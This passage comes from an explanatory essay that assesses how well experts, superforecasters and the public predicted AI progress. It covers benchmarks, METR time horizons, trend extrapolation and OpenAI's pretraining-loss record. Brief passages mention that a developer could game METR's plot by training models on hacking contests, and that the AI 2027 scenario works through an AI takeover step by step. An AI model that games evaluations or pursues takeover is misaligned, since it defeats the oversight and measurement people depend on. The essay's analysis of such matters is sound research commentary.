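| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups thought all four outcomes were unlikely, and the superforecasters gave them lower probabilities than the experts did. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios in the last column, and the record would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But better language models drove all four. If the outcomes therefore count as a single surprise, the record favors the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

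Part of the experts' lead may also have come from having heard about Minerva in time, as Steinhardt suggests. In the first round, around July 2022, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, even though Minerva had just reached 50%. They raised their forecasts in the second round.

Outside AI, the forecasters who expected more progress were less accurate. The domain experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field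 moves fast and less accurate otherwise.

Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups almost equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's own forecasts.

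However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The rules had an advantage, since many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, but the result is still modest for people with so much expertise.

### Forecasts for a single year

People who took the AI 2025 survey had to forecast only about a year ahead, and most of the questions were about benchmarks whose scores were already rising. Epoch AI reports the medians below. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a human expert. SWE-bench Verified tests software repairs, Cybench tests hacking, and OSWorld tests simple computer use.

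| Measure, end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

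Two medians were almost exactly right, and one benchmark forecast was too high. The accuracy of the FrontierMath median was partly luck. Around the time the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 model raised the record from 2% to about 25%. People who answered before this news gave a median about 30% below the eventual score, and those who answered after it gave a median about 10% above. The overall median of 40% fell between the two.

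The forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was the least accurate of the benchmark forecasts. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on it because those scores would attract scrutiny. Others said the test looked hard, and they didn't extend the existing trend.

The revenue question gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. This explains only part of their error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the higher starting figure, but it actually grew about 4.8-fold.

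About a third of the respondents also gave 80% intervals. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the outcome, compared with 73% on public concern and 58% on revenue. The average over the seven questions was 77%. The respondents judged their uncertainty about benchmarks fairly well but were overconfident about revenue. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% intervals in a similar exercise and found that the intervals were too narrow.

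The survey's respondents were an unusual group. Most found it through the newsletter and social-media posts of AI Digest, which ran it, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Those respondents predicted higher benchmark scores than the ones who expected such machines later, but their predictions were no more accurate.

### Forecasts that AI overtook within weeks

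The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a broader group that regularly answers new questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in industry and think tank researchers, as well as 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

In the fourth survey, in late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, matching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

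One reader of that report pointed out that the problem set was tiny. It had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. AI models as a group had therefore improved less than the jump from one problem to five suggests. The forecast was still much too low, but its error of 19 percentage points amounted to only about three problems.

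In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, at an 80% success rate, which gives shorter horizons than the usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

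By then, the superforecasters no longer expected less progress than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. In the fourth survey, the experts had usually expected more progress where the two groups disagreed. Evidence therefore seems able to change superforecasters' caution about AI, so the old rankings may not predict who will do best next.

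Forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Murphy and colleagues find that differences between experts account for roughly half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

There was also a dispute about what one number from LEAP's first survey meant. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. The survey asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

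Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean a 55% chance of victory. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Another is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Both could answer 23%, but the second sees no chance that a majority will choose "rapid".

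One of the survey's researchers defended the format because a panel vote gives the Forecasting Research Institute a result it can use to reward accurate answers. But the institute corrected its wording to describe the result as a forecast of how the panel will vote, and it acknowledges the change in a note on *Introducing LEAP*.

The critics also objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI completing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The researcher replied that respondents could choose the slow scenario as the "best match" even if they expected slower progress, and that some thought AI had already reached it. If people disagree about what AI can do today, some of the differences between their forecasts come from that disagreement.

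### A proof 28 years early

The largest errors were in mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 AI Impacts survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One milestone in the survey was AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The median date was about 2054, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, who was also a LEAP panelist. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) calls his own estimate, a 7% chance by the end of 2027, "woefully off".

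In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one of the seven already, with a September result from OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though nobody had formally validated it. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had found a proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. Alpöge released it on November 20 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so a strict judge might not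 say that AI solved the problem alone. LEAP's version of the question also counts AI that "substantially" assists, which avoids this difficulty. In August or September 2025, the median expert on that panel gave this a 60% chance by 2040.

A forecaster whose median date was 28 years late can still have given the actual date some chance, because a median is only the point at which someone thinks the odds are even. Suppose a researcher in December 2024 thought that the chance of a proof was the same every year and would add up to 50% by 2054. That works out to about 2.3% per year, or about a 4% chance of a proof by November 2026. The same calculation from LEAP's 60% by 2040 gives about 7%. People who thought that AI would need years of improvement before it had any chance would have given a lower probability.

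Forecasters had also underestimated AI performance on MATH, FrontierMath in 2026 and the olympiad, so it is hard to attribute their miss on the proof to bad luck, even though a well-calibrated forecaster should occasionally see events this unlikely.

### Did everyone underestimate AI?

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts by group and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Others who scored different lists of claims have reached the opposite conclusion about the optimists.

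Todd's forecasts were among the bolder ones, but some were still far too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He expected an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of the year, about twice what most forecasters expected, and in October he thought it seemed on track. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

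But some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the actual pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and later at about 75%. The AI 2025 respondents overestimated public concern about technology, and Steinhardt's contestants overestimated resistance to altered images. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

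Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. They deserve only modest credit for this, because national output and employment rarely change much in 18 months. Still, many of the people who underestimated what AI could do were right about its short-run economic effects.

The underestimates are also far from independent, and forecasts that share an assumption about the pace of progress provide little more evidence together than one would alone. Epoch AI observes that scores on its five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. When models improve quickly, different groups of forecasters therefore guess too low on many questions in the same year. Todd traces many of his errors to his uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast a rate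 between the faster and slower trends, but the faster one continued.

The choice of what to forecast also makes surprises on the high side more likely. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that current AI fails, so scores start low and have far more room to rise than to fall. One reader of Steinhardt's first report gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. The reader suggested using the usual rate of improvement on new benchmarks as a base rate. A forecaster who did this in 2021 might have given high MATH scores more than a negligible chance.

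Questions about dates have a similar problem. If an event forecast for 2040 happens in 2026, the forecast was clearly too late, but nobody can tell whether a forecast of 2040 was too early until that year has passed. The date questions resolved so far therefore overrepresent events that came sooner than expected. Resolved questions can be a small share of the total, as in the 2022 tournament, but Open Philanthropy (2023) could score 69 of the 111 AI questions it had commissioned from Metaculus four years earlier.

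Cotra's predictions for 2026 show that the choice of task matters. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored ten of them in mid-August. Of the five tasks she had considered about 80% likely, AI had clearly done two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's mathematical olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. She had given five harder tasks about a 20% chance, and AI had arguably done one of them, producing research good enough for a leading mathematics or computer science journal.

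AI had then done four of the ten tasks with more than four months of the year left, and her probabilities implied five by the end of the year. Her probabilities held up well, even though she felt that AI was passing such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. No AI had organized a wedding for 100 guests, which involves vague wishes and unreliable suppliers.

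Forecasts made one year ahead have generally been more accurate than those made several years ahead. The median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most benchmarks, as were Steinhardt's for 2023. The tournament's forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were far off, as was the researchers' predicted date for a famous proof. But two of the worst misses, on MATH in 2022 and on LiveCodeBench Pro, were in forecasts made about a year ahead.

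Forecasts can depend as much on who makes them as on how far ahead they look. The median forecast among AI 2025 respondents was a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025. Several months later, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the LEAP panel's forecasts. Most panelists therefore predicted a lower score than the AI 2025 median, even though they had more recent evidence and a later deadline.

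A simple correction, such as doubling every forecast, would not have worked reliably. Someone who doubled the median FrontierMath forecast because of the MATH result would have predicted 80% for the end of 2025, almost twice the actual score. Doubling Todd's forecast for 2026 would have given 64%, which was still too low. The past errors are a better reason to raise the upper end of an interval than to move its center by a fixed amount.

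Forecasting benchmarks well doesn't show that someone can judge more distant questions. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100.

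## How far ahead can a trend line be trusted?

Some forecasts that underestimated AI progress came from people who saw a rising trend but chose not to extend it, as with the Cybench hacking test. Extending the trend would have produced a more accurate forecast in that case. Finding out whether it usually does requires testing the method on many technologies whose later history is known.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend lines on the past costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fiber and DNA sequencing. For each technology, they took the trend over five years and extended it by up to 20 years, using no later data. They repeated this for every possible starting year, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

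### Why errors grow

Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. They used logarithms because a steady percentage change then becomes a straight line. Each year the logarithm y moves by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In this model shocks are permanent, so after a bad year costs continue to fall from their new, higher level. The usual way of fitting a trend line assumes that costs return to the line after a bad year, which makes distant forecasts look more reliable than they are.

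A forecast τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. The first is that unpredictable shocks pile up. If they are independent and each has variance K², they add τK² to the variance of the forecast error. The second is that the forecaster has to estimate the drift from a record of m yearly changes, and the estimate has a variance of K²/m. Any mistake in it repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes τ²K²/m. Together:

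variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, misjudging the trend adds more to the expected error than future shocks do.

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond had data on 33 yearly changes, with an average fall of about 10%. K, the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost, was 0.15. Extending the trend by ten years gives a forecast of $0.30. The forecast error in log cost has a variance of 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or about 0.29, and a standard deviation of 0.54. The 95% range is $0.10 to $0.89, or from about a third of the forecast to three times it. With only five yearly changes, the range would be $0.06 to $1.56.

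Real shocks were correlated, with one year of unusually fast progress tending to precede another, and the squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this correlation, errors grew with the horizon much as they expected. They found no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied, though few of their records were long enough to test this.

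Several of the technologies had clear breaks, where costs began to fall at a different rate. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, but they tested forecasts that spanned them, so the errors they report include the breaks' effects. They concluded that breaks were neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless. Longer records also gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they tested in detail, whereas older data would have made forecasts worse if trends had broken often.

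These results are encouraging for people who extrapolate, but they apply only to technologies already known to have improved. Farmer and Lafond had dropped 13 technologies whose costs showed no significant fall, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known that solar power would get cheaper and nuclear power would not. Farmer and Lafond also found that the faster a technology improved, the more erratic its progress was, and AI has improved faster than anything in their sample.

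### How METR measures a time horizon

AI forecasters extrapolate METR's trend most often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure because nobody could say what a benchmark score meant for real work. Kwa and colleagues chose the time tasks take humans as a unit that people would understand.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR draws its trend line. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The average time of those who succeed is the task's length. Next, an AI agent with access to software tools attempts every task six times, and staff check whether it cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the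 length at which that chance is 50%. Finally, METR plots the horizons of successive leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The curve relates the length of a task to the odds of success. Suppose an agent's odds halve each time task length doubles, and its 50% horizon is four hours. Its odds are even on four-hour tasks, 2 to 1 on two-hour tasks, and 4 to 1 on one-hour tasks. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

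An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people four hours, though it usually finishes them much faster than people do. That rate is an average across tasks, and the agent's chances on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of those that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also those of newcomers, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

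### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months. AI progress seems to have sped up, but some of the difference comes from which models and tasks METR included.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much these choices matter. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, and then re-estimated the doubling time.

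| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Each column shows the speed-up, because later starting dates give shorter doubling times on the same tasks. Each row shows the effect of changing the tasks. The first row hardly tests this effect, since METR reused the oldest models' original horizons instead of remeasuring them. In the second row, progress looks about a quarter faster on the revised tasks, although most of the models are the same. The revision lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

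The choice of doubling time makes a large difference within two years. The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. Twenty months later, that horizon would be 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours, with a seven-month doubling time, and 2^(20/3.6), or about 47 hours, with a 3.6-month doubling time. METR reported 27 hours in November 2026, which would imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. That figure is rough because the two measurements are on different scales. METR had warned in May that its existing tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours, and the 27 hours comes from new, harder tasks.

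Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough idea of how surprising this was. A seven-month doubling time is a drift of 1.19 a year in natural logarithms, compared with 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest of their 53 technologies. If AI progress is as erratic relative to its speed as progress in those technologies was, K is about 0.92. With a six-year record, the standard deviation of a 20-month forecast is then 1.34, or a factor of 3.8 either way, so the forecast of 7 hours becomes a range from about 2 to 28 hours. A result of 27 hours is near the top of that range, and about one result in six should be that high or higher, so by this estimate it was only moderately surprising.

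That calculation may understate the surprise. It applies a pattern in costs to a technology that has improved faster than any Farmer and Lafond studied. METR also described its early record as smooth, which suggests smaller shocks and therefore a bigger surprise.

The same disagreement about the rate soon matters more than everything else in a forecast. Two years after November 2026, a seven-month doubling time would bring the horizon from 27 hours to about 290 (around seven working weeks), while a doubling time of 3.6 months would bring it to about 2,700 hours, more than a working year. Using only recent data may give a better estimate of the current rate, but it shortens the record. In the variance formula, the multiplier for a two-year forecast rises from 2.7 with six years of data to 4 with two years.

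### Which errors would bend the line

An error that makes every task seem twice as long doubles every time horizon on METR's chart but leaves the doubling time unchanged. Critics of the chart have found many problems of this kind, which matter less for forecasting the trend than for claims about what AI can do today. An error distorts the trend only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones.

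ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the trend by allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which METR treats as exact. Plausible errors in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, which would distort the slope of the trend.

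METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the data determine this relationship and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than making the next tenfold gain, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in early 2025, so models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range in those two years. This may account for part of the apparent speed-up after 2023, but it can't explain rapid growth above an hour.

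Long tasks are also the ones METR knows least about. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January collection, and METR estimated the times for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks between two and four hours long in the original collection, most of them from hacking contests, so an AI company could have raised its models' horizon by training them for such contests.

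The more serious question for forecasts of AI's usefulness is whether progress on real work follows the same trend. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In the November update, METR added tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

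Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted scores on another index to get the METR estimates, which adds error, but the gap is too big to dismiss. If it stayed at 33-fold, real work would follow the same trend about five doublings later, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply. If so, the delay will keep growing, and METR's doubling time is wrong for real work.

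### Why percentages mislead

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right. A straight line through these percentages is a poor way to extrapolate because it eventually passes 100% and treats a two-point gain as the same achievement anywhere on the scale. Log-odds, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) where p is the share of tasks the model gets right, avoid both problems.

| Change in score | Percentage points gained | Log-odds gained |
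|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 | 0.08 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is close to one from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of success. On a chart of percentages, the first rise is barely visible. Log-odds are preferable because most benchmarks have a few very easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between, so a model that improves steadily will gain few points at first, then many, then few again. People who saw no progress in a score of 2% on FrontierMath may have been looking at the early, slow part of this pattern.

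Measuring benchmark scores in log-odds removes a distortion from the trend line, but extrapolating the line still assumes steady progress. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year, a gain of 3.5 in log-odds. Repeating that gain would have brought it to 96% by the end of 2026, while repeating the gain in percentage points would have brought it to 79%. The actual score had reached 94% by September. The same method would have failed on MATH, where the score jumped from 6.9% to 50.3%. Repeating that gain on either scale would have given about 93% a year later, but the actual score was 69.6%.

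No scale is correct for every purpose, and the choice of scale can change what a comparison shows. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared six models' scores on the MMLU exam and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gap between two models was almost the same on both tests when measured in log-odds, but about 31% wider on MMLU-Pro when measured in percentages. An analyst who joined the two sets of scores into one trend line could therefore find an acceleration in percentages that doesn't appear in log-odds.

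### Exponential or S-curve?

Nothing grows exponentially forever, so skeptics often suggest that AI is on an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. The usual formula for one is:

H(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which growth reaches half the ceiling, and r sets the early rate of growth. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula is almost exactly L × e^(r(t − t₀)), which is an exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving t₀ one doubling time later gives almost the same early curve. Early data can therefore show how fast something is growing, but they contain almost no information about where growth will level off.

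An S-curve separates slowly from the exponential that matches its early growth. The exponential is only 1% higher when the S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, 11% higher at 10% of the ceiling, and twice as high at half the ceiling. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 3 hours to about 12, so the error in one measurement could hide even a twofold gap. Measurements of several models in a row would reveal it, but by then most of the slowdown would have happened. With an early doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 10% of the ceiling to 50% takes only about 11 months.

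METR doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and small changes in the early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. It found that an exponential fit the record up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which accelerates until it becomes infinite on a particular date. That is a good reason to use the exponential for the next year or two, but it isn't evidence about 2035, because an S-curve with a high enough ceiling would have fit just as well.

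Arguments for a coming slowdown therefore have to be based on what is driving progress. Since 2024, AI companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. They started from a low level, so they could increase the computing power used for it much faster than their total computing power. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this may be a one-time boost. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much computing power as the earlier stage of training, it can grow no faster than the total. Progress would then return to the older, slower trend, less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

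*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, used a similar argument in early 2026 to predict that the pace would drop back in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold growth in a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate METR reported in November. Growth had not slowed by then, but the prediction could still come true in 2027.

An industry-wide trend can also hide what individual companies are doing. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist compares companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. Each company sped up only once, but a chart of the best model from any company appears to show two accelerations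 in a row, which might lead someone to expect a third. If both speedups came from scaling up reinforcement learning, the second was Anthropic making the same gain later than OpenAI.

The evidence for a break also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on an index made from WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fit best. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions, which fits the view that the break came from a particular kind of training.

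### Seven systems out of 62

If progress depends on computing power, forecasters could predict a slowdown from plans for chips and data centers. They would need to know how much computing power went into each model and how capable the model turned out to be. In August 2026, Costa looked for public data on both for 62 well-known AI systems. Costa found an estimate of training compute (the total number of calculations used in training) for 43 systems, a METR time horizon for 26, and both for only seven.

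More data of the same kind would not fix this. All 26 systems with a horizon were closed, meaning the developer keeps the model's inner workings private. All 35 open systems had a compute estimate but no horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, had no compute estimate. Only seven systems had both, and because they are mostly from one period, a line through them can't separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods or data.

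Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%, came from METR's January collection of tasks. Those results share tasks and methods, so they share any mistakes. If all 52 points fall close to a line, they support the trend more like one long experiment than 52 separate ones.

Changing the tasks adds another uncertainty. Seven systems had horizons measured on both METR's original and revised tasks, and each doubling on the original tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the revised ones, with a plausible range of 1.02 to 1.39. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% stretch in the scale would take about 31 systems measured on both. The sample does not include every AI system, and Costa does not conclude that forecasting is impossible. But forecasters need to say which version of the test they mean when they predict, for example, "24 hours by the end of 2026".

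### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record that few outsiders had expected to see. Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, also called log-perplexity (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

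The figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from prediction, and he wants AI companies to use loss as a shared measure of progress. Unlike a benchmark score, loss isn't based on a set of tasks that a model can finish. OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same unpublished text, taken from the company's own code.

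*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers the 13 models in the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. METR called the acceleration very striking. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power and data used to train it, imply a slowdown, since each further reduction takes more computing power and data than the last.

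Anyone who had extended the 2022–2025 line would have missed this. They would also have been wrong about the years when the line held. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In that period, METR's estimated horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to more than three and a half hours for GPT-5. Most of that gain must have come from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

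In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time. He considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of what makes them useful.

The break in OpenAI's record may be partly an artifact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. That change came well before 2026, so it could more easily distort the older part of the line than cause the recent drop. OpenAI also acknowledges that its text sample was small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts that.

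Two broader measures of capability, the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, do not show the break that appears in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning before an answer. If so, a model can become much better at predicting text without an equal improvement in what it achieves when it can reason at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis that it has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

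If the break is real, its cause matters more to a forecaster than its size. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, in a model that appeared around March 2026. If so, the fast decline should end once that backlog is used up. It could instead continue if AI has begun to speed up AI research, which METR investigated at another company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Both explanations fit the same 13 points. Raschka would like to see those points plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

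## Why do specialists keep moving their dates for advanced AI?

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, extrapolating from past progress will give dates that are too late. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI, has tried to allow for this feedback since April 2025. It publishes new dates every few months and explains the changes. The dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, sometimes by more than a year at a time.

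### Five forecasts of four milestones

The group's best-known work is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research, and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what would happen step by step, and that the team wanted to do that.

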